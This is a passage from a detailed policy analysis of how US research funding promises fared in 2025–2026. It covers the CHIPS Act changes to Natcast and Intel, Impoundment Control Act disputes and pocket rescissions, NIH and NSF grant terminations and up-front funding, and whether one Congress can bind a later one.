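One former Commerce official told Zhang they doubted that the new plan matched the law. The department can reasonably reply that the centre's duties under the Act include an investment fund to help bring new technology to market. But those duties also include research, prototyping and training, and it is hard to see how stakes in separate companies would replace a laboratory that many companies could share.

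### Intel's grants become shares

Intel won the second-largest manufacturing award, $7.9 billion, in November 2024. By the following August it had received about $2.2 billion. The other $5.7 billion depended on progress at its factories, and by then the administration was saying publicly that it wanted better terms from award winners.

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for money the company had already been awarded. The $8.9 billion purchase used $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion awarded for the Secure Enclave program (Intel, 2025). The government was to receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake. It also gained the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business fell below 51 percent.

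The new agreement kept Intel's total award the same but changed its terms. Under the original award, Intel had to meet construction milestones before Commerce paid. The new agreement removed those milestones and promised the $5.7 billion as soon as practicable. Only the Secure Enclave money kept its old obligations. The government gave up its most direct means of making Intel build the factories for which Congress had appropriated the grants. In return, it received a financial asset and some protection against Intel selling its chip-making business.

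Intel's planned factory in Ohio shows the limits of either arrangement. In February 2025, while the milestones were still in force, the company postponed the factory's opening from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. Construction was still under way in June 2026.

The deal has done well as an investment so far, though its value has swung widely. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that the shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is more than two and a half times what the government paid, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks taxpayers got a bad price. Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the Act, objected on other grounds, saying that Congress never intended the government to take a major stake in Intel or any other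 large company.

A court could still undo the deal that gave the government a 10% stake in Intel. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that documents from the case describe the department's pressure on Intel to accept the deal, and that a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. Intel warned investors in 2025 that the courts, Congress or the administration might later void the deal.

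Other manufacturers' award terms have mostly stayed the same. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. Commerce gave Micron, a memory chip maker, another $275 million after the company promised to invest more.

### Why the sum was safer than its use

Advance appropriation protected the $52.7 billion total because reducing it required a new law. Purposes and recipients had much weaker protection, since the statute set the yearly sums but left most of the choice of recipients to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could end Natcast's role without Congress's approval, and the department could renegotiate Intel's terms because they were in a contract that both parties could amend.

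Congress could have specified more of this in the 2022 act. It did reserve $2 billion of the incentives for older types of chip, which a Secretary who preferred advanced chips could not simply ignore. It could also have named an operator for the research centre, or authorized Commerce to create one, which would have removed the legal argument used against Natcast. Specifying more would have reduced flexibility, however, because a statute naming Natcast would have protected it even if it had proved a poor manager.

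## How the executive branch can withhold or redirect promised money

Commerce's decisions on Natcast and Intel changed how CHIPS money would be used after Congress had set the amount. The executive branch has other ways to interfere with research money, whether Congress provides it for one year or promises it in advance. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration refused an emergency designation, let appropriations expire, cancelled thousands of research grants and delayed new ones.

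### What the Impoundment Control Act allows

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 gives the President two lawful ways to hold back appropriated money, both of which begin with a "special message" to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains them in its online guide, *Impoundment Control Act*.

A deferral delays spending, at most until the end of the fiscal year. The President may propose one only to prepare for contingencies, to achieve savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it. Opposition to a programme is not a permitted reason.

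A rescission request asks Congress to cancel the money, and the President may make one for any reason, including policy. The White House can hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. Inaction by Congress usually hurts research programmes, but here it protects them, because the agency gets the money back when the 45 days end. For example, if the President asks on 1 March to cancel $50 million of NSF's grants and Congress does nothing, NSF gets the money back in mid-April, with more than five months left to spend it.

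GAO finds no violation when an agency is taking reasonable steps to run a programme but the money still goes out late. It calls this a "programmatic delay", which falls outside the Act. GAO reviews every special message, reports withholdings that the President has not disclosed, and can sue in federal court to have money released.

### The refused emergency designation

None of these rules applied when NSF lost its construction money for FY2025. On 15 March 2025 the President signed the full-year continuing resolution, which included $234 million in emergency money for large research facilities. NSF could spend it only if he accepted the emergency designation. On 24 March the White House sent Congress a list of the emergency items he accepted, which did not include this money. According to the Congressional Research Service, he held that Congress had "improperly designated" it.

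The process took nine days, with no 45-day review period and no vote. The sum was 2.6 percent of NSF's budget but all that Congress had provided that year for building large facilities.

The President's objection had some merit, since building laboratories is not an emergency in any ordinary sense. Congress had probably used the emergency label to keep the money outside that year's spending cap. The label also gave him a veto over a single item, which he does not have over ordinary appropriations.

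The effect on construction is hard to isolate. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2026) found delays of up to 27 months since its June 2024 report. NSF blamed budget uncertainty and labour shortages, among other things, and some of the delays may have begun before the money became unavailable.

### Rescission requests that arrive too late

On 25 September 2026, the President asked Congress to cancel $810 million from 11 accounts. The request included $28 million for health research that the administration called wasteful or duplicative, according to Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026). The fiscal year ended five days later, and the House was away until after the November elections. A 45-day hold that begins in late September lasts until after the money expires, when an agency can no longer use it for new awards. Budget specialists call such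 a late request a pocket rescission. For the 45 days to end before the fiscal year does, a request has to reach Congress by about 16 August, or earlier if a recess pauses the count.

The White House argues that the 1974 law allows late requests because it does not expressly prohibit them. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a review sent to Congress on 29 September, rejects this because the law says the money must be made available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. GAO's reading is better because, if late requests were allowed, a President could cancel any expiring appropriation by waiting until September, and the requirement for Congress's approval would mean very little.

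GAO's opinion that the funding cancellation violated budget law would probably have no practical effect unless GAO went to court, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The White House budget director, Russ Vought, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan".

Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the White House had held the funds back for months to make the cancellation possible. The largest item was $567 million for refugee programmes. Carlile (2026), in *The Rescission Package at Year-End*, found that in the last week of September the health department changed the records of 93 shelter grants, moving $383.5 million of their costs from expiring money to newer money. The grants stayed the same size, but the change increased the expiring balance, which the White House budget office (OMB) then withheld.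 The records do not show why the department did this. An agency that holds money from several years for the same research programme could make the same switch.

The administration had tried the tactic a year earlier on $4.9 billion of foreign aid (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). It sent that request on 28 August 2025, 33 days before the money expired, and the Supreme Court declined to force the spending. The Court's order found a "sufficient showing" that the law did not allow the lawsuit, gave weight to the President's conduct of foreign affairs, and said it was not a final determination on the merits. Roll Call reported this a day after its first report on the 2026 request, which had overstated the order by saying the Court had ruled that the administration had the right to cancel the aid.

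The foreign affairs argument would not help defeat a claim over domestic health research. The doubt about who may sue would still apply and could be enough to defeat a university's case. In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said he expected the courts to make the final decision.

### Slow release and slow awards

An agency can also fall behind on spending without anyone formally refusing to spend. Before NIH awards a grant, specialists must review the application and then an advisory council consider it. NIH has to announce both groups' meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 days ahead. On 21 January 2025 the health department told its agencies to stop submitting documents to the Register without a political appointee's approval. NIH published no notices of review meetings until 4 March, and without meetings it could make few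 new awards.

OMB can intervene later, when it releases the money. In late July 2025, it reportedly told NIH to stop issuing grants and then reversed itself. For *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025), GAO asked the health department for the release documents, and the department replied that OMB had them. By then, OMB had removed such records from its public websites.

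GAO concluded that NIH had broken the 1974 law. NIH committed $12.8 billion to grants and other awards from February to June 2025, compared with $20.6 billion in the same months of 2024, and the President had sent no special message. The department replied that the pause was over and that NIH had scheduled or held 837 review meetings from 24 March to 30 June, 186 more than a year earlier. GAO was not persuaded, because review meetings do not prove that NIH was awarding the money. It contrasted NIH with an Energy Department research agency that had delayed awards in 2017 for a policy review. GAO had found no violation in that case because the agency kept approving projects during the review and eventually released nearly all the money.

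NIH committed its whole grants budget by the end of September 2025, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a study by the Association of American Medical Colleges. The $8 billion gap that GAO measured was therefore temporary.

The next year started even more slowly. The government shut down from 1 October to 11 November, and by the end of November NIH had awarded about 5 percent of what it had awarded by that point in earlier years. By the end of March it had made 54 percent fewer new and competing awards than two years before (competing awards include renewals that must compete again for funding). It then committed $6.6 billion in August and again used its full budget, $35.2 billion. Universities got the money, but they had to decide whether to keep staff and admit students before they knew which grants would arrive.

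Laying off the staff who run a grant programme can also keep its money from being spent. In October 2026 GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality* found that the health department had illegally withheld research money after it laid off the agency's grant administrators. GAO explained that, because Congress had appropriated a lump sum, the department could have moved the money to other research the appropriation allowed, but could not leave it unspent.

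GAO's list of recent impoundment decisions includes none about NSF. The main legal fight over that agency has been about grants it cancelled.

### Terminated grants

In January 2025 the President ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed. NIH reviewed its existing awards and terminated more than 1,800 between February and June. NSF ended more than 1,600, worth over $1 billion. NSF told recipients that their projects "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities" and did not accuse them of wrongdoing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*.

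When an agency terminates a grant, it cancels whatever part of its commitment the university has not yet drawn. The agency can give that money to someone else if it is still within its period of availability. If the money has expired, the agency cannot use it for a new grant, so the termination effectively cuts research funding.

In its NIH decision, GAO did not address whether NIH had the authority to terminate grants. That question went to the courts, where much of the argument has been about which court should decide it.

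In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts called NIH's grant terminations "void and illegal" and ordered it to restore some of the funding (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). That August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH stop paying while the case continued. It reasoned that disputes over terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. It left in place the part of the ruling against the NIH guidance behind the terminations. A win in the claims court may bring compensation, but perhaps long after a laboratory has lost its staff.

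NSF's grantees also lost an early ruling in September 2025, when a judge declined to halt the agency's grant terminations while the lawsuit proceeded, according to *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (Lakhani, 2025).

The rulings of 2026 were mixed but leaned towards grant recipients:

- In June a federal court in Illinois sent a dispute over two education grants to the claims court but thought it could probably keep the free-speech claims, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*.
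- In July a Massachusetts judge held that the administration could not use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of grants it had already awarded and then cancel them, as Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* reported.
- In October the federal appeals court in Boston heard the government's appeal over its freeze of more than $2 billion in Harvard's grants. The judges seemed to doubt that the case belonged in the claims court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.
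- On 16 November the Supreme Court refused to hear the administration's appeal over grants to University of California researchers from NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) notes that this leaves standing a ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment.

The California case brought researchers their largest result. Lower courts had ordered the administration to restore roughly $1 billion of the university's grants, according to CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). But the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case sets no national precedent, and the lower-court rulings help most where an agency cancelled a grant because of the views it associated with the work. A researcher whose field simply fell out of favour would have a weaker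 free-speech claim and might be able to turn only to the claims court.

### Paying for whole grants at once

NIH normally funds a five-year project one year at a time, renewing the grant each year without a new competition. Under up-front funding, it commits all five years' money at the start. The grant's total cost stays the same, but all of it comes out of the first year's budget.

Suppose a programme has a fixed budget of $100 million a year, and each of its grants costs $1 million a year for five years. In a steady state, it runs 100 projects and starts 20 each year. It then starts paying the full $5 million for each new grant up front, while finishing payments on older grants year by year.

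| Year | Owed to older grants ($ million) | Left for new grants ($ million) | New grants | Projects running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

Over the first four years the programme starts 40 grants instead of 80, with no cut to its budget. New grants return to 20 a year in year five, but the number of running projects does not get back to 100 until year nine. If 100 teams apply each year, the share that succeed drops at first from 20 percent to 4 percent. (About 20 percent has been NIH's usual rate for two decades, according to Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, who once ran an NIH institute.)

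NIH's actual change was much milder, as AAMC's estimates show. The two middle rows below are partly worked out from its percentages.

| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants awarded | 64,000 | 58,500 | 56,600 |
| New and competing grants | 16,000 | 13,000 | 15,680 |
| All other grants, mostly yearly renewals | 48,000 | 45,500 | 40,900 |
| Up-front money for new and competing research projects | $964 million | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
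| Share of those projects paid up front | 10% | 25% | 22% |

About half of the projects paid up front were small exploratory grants lasting at most two years, which take much less from a single year's budget than a five-year grant does.

New and competing grants fell by 19 percent in FY2025. Up-front funding was probably one cause, but it cannot be the only one, because NIH spent nearly as much this way in FY2026 and new grants almost recovered. The example suggests that they recovered partly because up-front funding reduces new grants most in its first year, when the agency still owes money on all its older grants. NIH would also have had fewer renewals to pay for in 2026 because of the terminations and the small number of grants started in 2025.

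The total number of grants NIH awarded fell 12 percent over two years, but the loss of research was smaller. NIH counts each yearly renewal as an award, so a project it paid for in full in 2025 does not appear in the 2026 count even though the work continues.

The administration has defended up-front payment as a way to free later budgets from old commitments, and in the example the agency owes nothing to older grants by year five. Up-front payment also means that a project doesn't depend on later funding from Congress, although the agency can still terminate the project. According to AAMC, a more immediate motive was that NIH had fallen behind and needed to commit its whole FY2025 budget before the deadline, and large up-front awards use up money quickly.

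Critics reply that fewer researchers receive funding while the change takes effect. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a grant in those years, and a laboratory that closes in the meantime will not benefit from the improvement in later budgets.

In the FY2026 appropriations law, Congress limited NIH's spending on multi-year awards to the FY2025 amount, and NIH spent slightly less than that. The limit stopped further growth but let NIH keep most of its shift toward these awards, because FY2025 spending on them was already more than double the FY2024 amount.

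### The cuts Congress refused

For FY2026 the President asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 56.9 percent and NIH's by about 40 percent. The request would have cut NSF's education account by three-quarters. Congress instead cut NSF's budget by 3 percent and raised NIH's slightly.

Withholding money did not give the executive branch the cuts that Congress had refused to enact. Those cuts came to about $24 billion in a single year. The $234 million for NSF's facilities and the $28 million of health research cancelled in September 2026 add up to about 1 percent of that. The true loss was larger, because this comparison leaves out expired money from terminated grants, which no other project could use. But NIH committed its full grants budget in both years, which it could not have done if the White House had imposed a 40 percent cut without Congress.

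The administration did change which projects survived, when universities got their money, and how many new teams got funding. Congress decides very little of that when it sets a total for NIH.

### Whether money without an expiry date is safer

Unlike most of NIH's appropriation, the Cures Act's money had no expiry date, which changes the risks in several ways.

A pocket rescission cannot work on money that never expires, because the money is still available after the 45 days and the law requires its release. Multi-year money with a fixed term is vulnerable mainly in its last year. For example, the refugee money that lapsed in September 2026 was appropriated in FY2024 for three years.

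Terminations also do less damage because when NIH cancels a grant paid for from the Cures account, the unspent money returns to the account, and NIH can award it again for work the Act allows. In FY2025 the account recovered $5.3 million of earlier commitments, according to OpenOMB's *NIH Innovation, CURES Act*, a copy of OMB's release document for the account. Such recoveries can come from reduced grants as well as cancelled ones.

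Multi-year money is more exposed to delay than one-year money. Officials must commit one-year money by 30 September, and NIH committed its whole budget in 2025 because it rushed to meet that deadline. Officials holding money without a deadline face no such pressure and can more easily excuse a pause. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* explains that GAO cleared the Interior Department of illegally pausing a water-recycling programme partly because the programme ran until November 2026, so a break of about a month had not "meaningfully slowed" it.

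Some delays are illegal, however, even when funds remain available for a long time. Congress gave the Energy Department $100 million a year from FY2022 to FY2026 to improve school buildings, and the money was available until spent. GAO's *Department of Energy—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) found that the department broke the law when it held back the FY2025 instalment for policy reasons.

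The Cures account fared well. NIH carried only $47 million from earlier years into FY2025, so there was little older money to withhold. While a stopgap law funded the government, OMB's apportionment document blocked $69.6 million of that year's $127 million. After Congress passed the full-year law, the next version on OpenOMB removed the block and set nothing aside for later years. The Cures Act's limits on use also kept the money within its four projects.

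On balance, money without an expiry date is safer, because a court, a later President or a change of mind can end a delay, while only Congress can restore an appropriation that has lapsed. The advantage is smaller for research that has to run continuously. If an administration withholds a study's money for three years, the money will still be available, but the study may have lost its staff and volunteers.

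## What can and cannot bind a later Congress

A university can at least argue that a President who withholds money Congress has appropriated is breaking the law, but it usually has no such argument when a later Congress declines to provide money that an earlier one promised. This is because each Congress may change its predecessors' laws. The Supreme Court worked out the limits of that rule in disputes over land, savings banks and health insurance.

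### Laws, property and "perpetual" promises

Georgia's legislature sold a large tract of land after the buyers promised some of its members a share. A later legislature annulled the sale, but by then people who knew nothing of the scheme had bought parts of the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court agreed that a legislature may repeal any general law that its predecessor had the power to pass. But it held that Georgia could not take back the land, because the sale had already happened and the buyers' rights had vested.

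The Court relied partly on the Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts. That ban does not apply to Congress, so a grantee suing the federal government would have to rely on the Court's vaguer appeal to principles common to free institutions. Justice Johnson, who wrote separately, relied on general principle alone. He argued that a legislature cannot give away its power to govern but can give away property, and that it loses control of any property it gives away.

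Congress can repeal NSF's budget targets at any time because they are general legislation. Money that a university received and spent last year is much closer to the land in Fletcher v. Peck, where the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not rescind a completed sale. A grant with three years still unpaid falls between the two, and the terms of the award mostly determine how much of the remaining money the university can claim.

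Strong wording in a statute does not bind a later Congress. Congress "perpetually dedicated" Rock Creek Park in Washington to public enjoyment and charged nearby landowners for the benefit to their property. When a later Congress told the city to build a fire station in the park, the neighbours sued. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Supreme Court ruled against them because the original dedication did not bind later Congresses. Their payments had not guaranteed how long the park would last.

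Calling a research fund "permanent" or "guaranteed" would give it no extra legal protection. A university that built a laboratory because Congress promised NSF larger budgets could not win in court on that basis either. The neighbours in Washington had also relied on a promise, and had paid towards it, but they still lost.

### Promises that cost money to break

During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count a paper asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward the capital that banking rules required. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and some of the banks failed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court left the new banking rules in force but held the government liable for breaking its contracts.

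Seven justices agreed that the government was liable but split across three opinions, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Justice Souter, in the lead opinion, read the contracts as a kind of insurance under which Congress could still change the rules, but the government would bear the cost if it did. He added that making contracts would be more expensive for the government if it could break them freely.

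NSF could use the same approach with an observatory, for example by signing a ten-year contract that set a sum the government would pay if it withdrew early. Congress could still close the observatory, but would save less by doing so. The agency would need legal authority to make such a promise, and Souter left the government free to argue in other cases that an agency had exceeded its powers. The Commerce Department made that kind of argument to get out of its agreement with Natcast.

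When NIH funds a project year by year, the university can expect money for the later years, but the government does not yet owe it. Up-front funding gives the university a firmer claim, though that claim still depends on the award's termination terms.

Congress can create a debt by statute, without a contract. The Affordable Care Act said that the health department "shall pay" insurers part of their losses on certain plans from 2014 to 2016, under a set formula. Congress never appropriated money for this, and for three years in a row it barred the agency in charge from using its main appropriation for the payments. The unpaid total passed $12 billion. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the insurers. The Court held that Congress had created the obligation by writing "shall pay" and had not repealed it by refusing to fund the agency's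 payments.

The Court drew on an 1886 case about an official whose salary Congress had fixed at $7,500. Congress later appropriated less, and the Court awarded him the difference. The insurers could collect from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court judgments against the government, so they needed no new vote in Congress.

Congress could use this to fund research such as the earthquake-resistant concrete programme. Suppose it had written in 2022 that NSF "shall pay" $1 million a year for five years to every university that opened a concrete laboratory meeting certain standards. A university that opened one and did the work could probably sue for the shortfall in any year when Congress provided too little. A later Congress could still end the programme, but it would have to say so clearly, because the government would still owe the money if Congress did nothing.

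NSF's actual funding targets do not create such a debt. They are authorizations of appropriations, and the Court listed "authorized to be appropriated" among the phrases Congress uses to limit an obligation. "Subject to the availability of appropriations" has the same effect. The targets also do not entitle any particular recipient to the money. NSF chooses among competing proposals, so no physicist could show that she was owed a particular share of the $9.1 billion shortfall for FY2026.

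Even a well-drafted duty to pay would suit research badly. The insurers waited until April 2020 for a ruling on losses that began in 2014, and a laboratory could lose its whole staff in that time. The Court also stressed that the insurers wanted payment for what they had already done, whereas most grants pay for future work. Room in the budget would also be hard to find. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate the cost of the insurance payments when Congress promised them, but it would probably estimate the cost of an open-ended promise to universities.

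A related device, contract authority, may be more practical. Congress sometimes uses it to let agencies sign contracts before it appropriates the money. The Supreme Court has explained that if Congress later refuses to appropriate the money, the contractor can most likely recover it in court. Contract authority for telescopes or computing centres would leave later appropriators with contractual obligations, which are harder to ignore than a funding target.

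### The argument over binding statutes

Posner and Vermeule would let Congress bind its successors directly. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later Congress might try to repeal the two-thirds rule by a simple majority and then repeal the ban. The drafters can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the rule as well. Congress might also redefine "bicycle" to get around the ban, but judges deal with such evasions in every area of law.

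They defend such laws on practical grounds. Lenders might charge a government less if a later majority could not easily repudiate its debts. Members of Congress who all want to close military bases, but know that each will fight for the one at home, might gladly bind themselves in advance. In a third example, which is close to a research budget, Congress enacts a large military budget and forbids later cuts without a two-thirds vote, to convince foreign adversaries that it is serious.

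Requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, or even a unanimous one, would not have protected NSF's targets, because appropriators provided less than section 10303 authorized without repealing it. Such a rule helps only if the earlier law provides the money itself, as Congress did for semiconductors. Posner and Vermeule also take no position on whether courts should enforce the rule, so courts might not stop a later Congress from breaking it.

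Stewart Sterk replied in defence of the traditional ban on statutes that bind later legislatures, as did Roberts and Chemerinsky in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Opponents of binding statutes argue on democratic grounds that today's majority should be able to govern itself, and that a party about to lose power would otherwise have a strong reason to lock in its programme. They also argue that the Constitution has its own procedure for changing the rules of lawmaking, which requires far more agreement than an ordinary bill.

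The democratic objection applies to research budgets with some force. The Cures Act set BRAIN's FY2025 funding at $91 million nine years ahead, and that amount no longer suited the programme when the year came. Congress could have added to it, but under a lock that also fixed the upper limit, it would have needed a supermajority to do so. The Supreme Court treats the ban on binding later Congresses as settled, so nobody designing a research fund today could count on a lock.

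### Making a promise hard to break in practice

Congress can also constrain its successors in other ways. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, in which legal rules make a policy harder to reverse, from functional entrenchment, in which political conditions do. They describe the case for policing only the formal kind as "uneasy". Posner and Vermeule's military example has a functional counterpart. Instead of locking in the budget, Congress could station troops abroad, knowing that bringing them home would hurt a later government politically.

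The chip subsidies worked partly in this way, because companies had begun hiring in expectation of them. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's broader version of the idea, in which successful social movements produce major laws and the agencies set up under those laws help keep them in place.

Congress can change the terms of a federal trust fund despite its name. In *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that Congress keeps a fund's promises when identifiable people have paid in and others have made plans that depend on it. Social Security meets both conditions. Workers pay a dedicated tax for decades and arrange their retirement around the pension, so they would object if Congress cut it.

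This theory is about politics rather than law. The neighbours of Rock Creek Park had paid in and made plans, but they lost. They were also few, and the fire station presumably helped many more people than it disturbed.

Most research funding commitments look weak by Patashnik's standard. General taxes pay for NIH, so taxpayers have no earmarked contribution that they could accuse Congress of misusing. Many of the patients who will benefit don't yet know that they will be ill. Researchers and universities depend on the money, but they can't claim it as a return on something they paid in. Two health research programmes come closer than most to meeting the standard.

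### Diabetes research: mandatory money on short renewals

Congress created the Special Diabetes Program in 1997, and it has since put more than $3.5 billion into type 1 diabetes research at NIH, according to Breakthrough T1D (2026), the main advocacy group for the disease. The money is mandatory, but each extension has an end date, and lately the dates have come quickly:

- In December 2024 Congress provided three more months, worth nearly $40 million, as Breakthrough T1D (2024) reported.
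- In November 2025 it extended the programme to 30 January 2026 with no increase, according to Breakthrough T1D (2025).
- In February 2026 it raised the yearly amount from $160 million to $200 million and moved the end date to 31 December 2026.

President Trump signed the February law on the 3rd, four days after the previous extension ran out.

A House bill, the *Special Diabetes Program Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025), would have provided steadier funding of $160 million a year through FY2030. Congress instead chose a larger yearly amount and set it to expire in less than eleven months. A Senate renewal bill was still in committee in May, according to *Special Diabetes Program for Indians Faces Funding Cliff Without Congressional Reauthorization* (2026), a report from the urban Indian health group NCUIH. As of early December, with less than four weeks left, Congress does not appear to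 have passed another extension.

Nobody pays into this programme, so if Patashnik's theory explains its survival, that survival must depend on the people who rely on it. They are well organised, and in 2024 Breakthrough T1D thanked the leaders of both parties in both chambers. A companion programme that pays for diabetes care and prevention among American Indians and Alaska Natives has 310 grant recipients and the same end date, according to the Indian Health Service's *Special Diabetes Program for Indians Receives $41 Million Increase for FY 2026*. The Senate bill would renew both programmes, and one of its two sponsors, Susan Collins, chairs the Appropriations Committee.

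That support kept the programme going, but its funding did not grow for a long time. Senator Susan Collins's office described a $10 million increase in March 2024 as the first in 20 years, which implies that funding had stayed at $150 million a year since about FY2004. By the price index that the Congressional Research Service uses for NIH, that sum lost about 42 percent of its buying power by FY2023. Even the record $200 million for FY2026 buys roughly 29 percent less research than $150 million did in FY2004.

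NIH's total budget, which depends almost entirely on yearly votes, lost only about 1 percent of its buying power between FY2004 and FY2023. Mandatory status kept the diabetes funding from being forgotten, but its supporters could easily end up defending the old amount at each renewal. Congress could have tied the amount to inflation when it first set it, though this would have raised the estimated cost.

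### Patient-centred outcomes research: a fund with its own fee

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) pays for studies that compare existing treatments. Congress established it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and gave it a trust fund lasting until 2019. Health insurers and employers who run their own health plans help finance the fund by paying a fee for each person they cover. In December 2019 Congress renewed the fund for another ten years.

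The institute was funded by a dedicated fee, which the diabetes programme lacks. The Prevention and Public Health Fund also had mandatory funding but no dedicated fee, and Congress cut it to help pay for the Cures Act. Patashnik's theory would predict that a programme without such a fee is easier to cut.

PCORI's fee fits this explanation only loosely, though, because a worker who pays the Social Security tax expects a pension, while an insurer that pays the fee gets research that its competitors can read for free. Insurers might well prefer to keep the money. The fee may have mattered more as revenue, since it covered part of the cost of renewal and Congress had to find less money elsewhere. One renewal is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations, and the institute's funding is next up for renewal in 2029.

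### The doubling of NIH's budget

Congress made the largest research increase in this comparison through ordinary appropriations, without any mechanism to bind later Congresses. It raised NIH's budget by 14 to 16.5 percent every year from FY1999 to FY2003. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NIH funding | In FY2024 prices | Compared with FY2003, after inflation |
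|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 29.9 | −40% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 50.2 | – |
| 2015 | 30.3 | 39.0 | −22% |
| 2023 | 47.7 | 49.4 | −2% |
| 2026 | 47.5 | 45.1 | −10% |

Over those five years NIH received $36.0 billion more than it would have if its budget had stayed at the FY1998 level. That is about the same as the $36.8 billion in growth that Congress promised NSF over five years in the CHIPS and Science Act, although a dollar bought more in 2003. Congress funded the NIH increase without having made a binding promise, but it did not fund the increase it had formally promised NSF.

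The growth stopped as soon as Congress lost interest. In the twelve years after the doubling, NIH's budget rose by less than 12 percent, while research prices rose by about 44 percent. In FY2015 NIH could still buy 30 percent more research than in FY1998, but it had lost more than half of the real gain. Laboratories that had expanded while the budget was growing were competing for a shrinking supply of grants.

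The Congressional Research Service's 2016 account of the Cures Act quotes a warning that the doubling of NIH's budget and the slowdown after it had "created an unsustainable hypercompetitive system". In May 2015 NIH's director, Francis Collins, told a Senate hearing that steady increases would be better than a large sum that later disappeared. Nineteen months later Congress passed the Cures Act, whose funding also rose and fell steeply, so a mechanism that guarantees funding can guarantee an uneven schedule as firmly as an even one.

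### How much credit the devices deserve

Congress provided all of the Cures Act money for NIH and 5 percent of the growth that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized for NSF. The way Congress wrote the two laws may not explain the whole gap, because the promises also differed in other ways.

NIH was more popular with Congress than NSF before either promise came due in full. From FY2017 to FY2022, NIH's funding apart from Cures money grew by 32 percent, while NSF's appropriation grew by about 18 percent. Congress might have funded an ordinary authorization for NIH fairly well in those years.

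The Cures money was also a small addition to NIH's budget, whereas the first CHIPS and Science target alone would have raised NSF's by more than a third. The results differ less in dollars than in percentages. Over four years, NSF received an average of about $350 million a year above its old budget, compared with an average Cures instalment of $480 million. Perhaps Congress was willing to provide a few hundred million dollars a year for either agency and had promised NSF far more than that. But most of NSF's extra money was a one-time supplement in the first year, so the comparison makes its result look better than it was.

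Timing explains less of the difference between Cures and CHIPS funding. Spending caps returned in FY2024, and a President hostile to the budgets of both NIH and NSF took office in 2025. From FY2024 to FY2026, the Cures account still received all $760 million on its schedule, while NSF received $356 million, or 1.5 percent, of a promised $23.7 billion increase.

Offsets probably helped the Cures Act to pass, but the semiconductor money had none and has survived too. Offsetting the cost of a commitment may make it easier to enact without making it harder for a later Congress to undo.

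Comparisons within a single agency are more persuasive, because the agency's popularity and the political moment are the same. In FY2026, the BRAIN Initiative's Cures money more than doubled, as scheduled, while the same appropriators barely raised its base funding. NSF received all its advance money for training chip workers in the same year that Congress cut the agency's education account. The sums are small, but the differences are hard to explain without the funding devices.

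The effect on an agency's total funding is much less certain. The Cures account protected specific payments to particular projects, but it probably added less than its full $4.8 billion to NIH's total.

Nor has either the Cures account or the chip money faced a Congress determined to take it back, as the Prevention Fund did.

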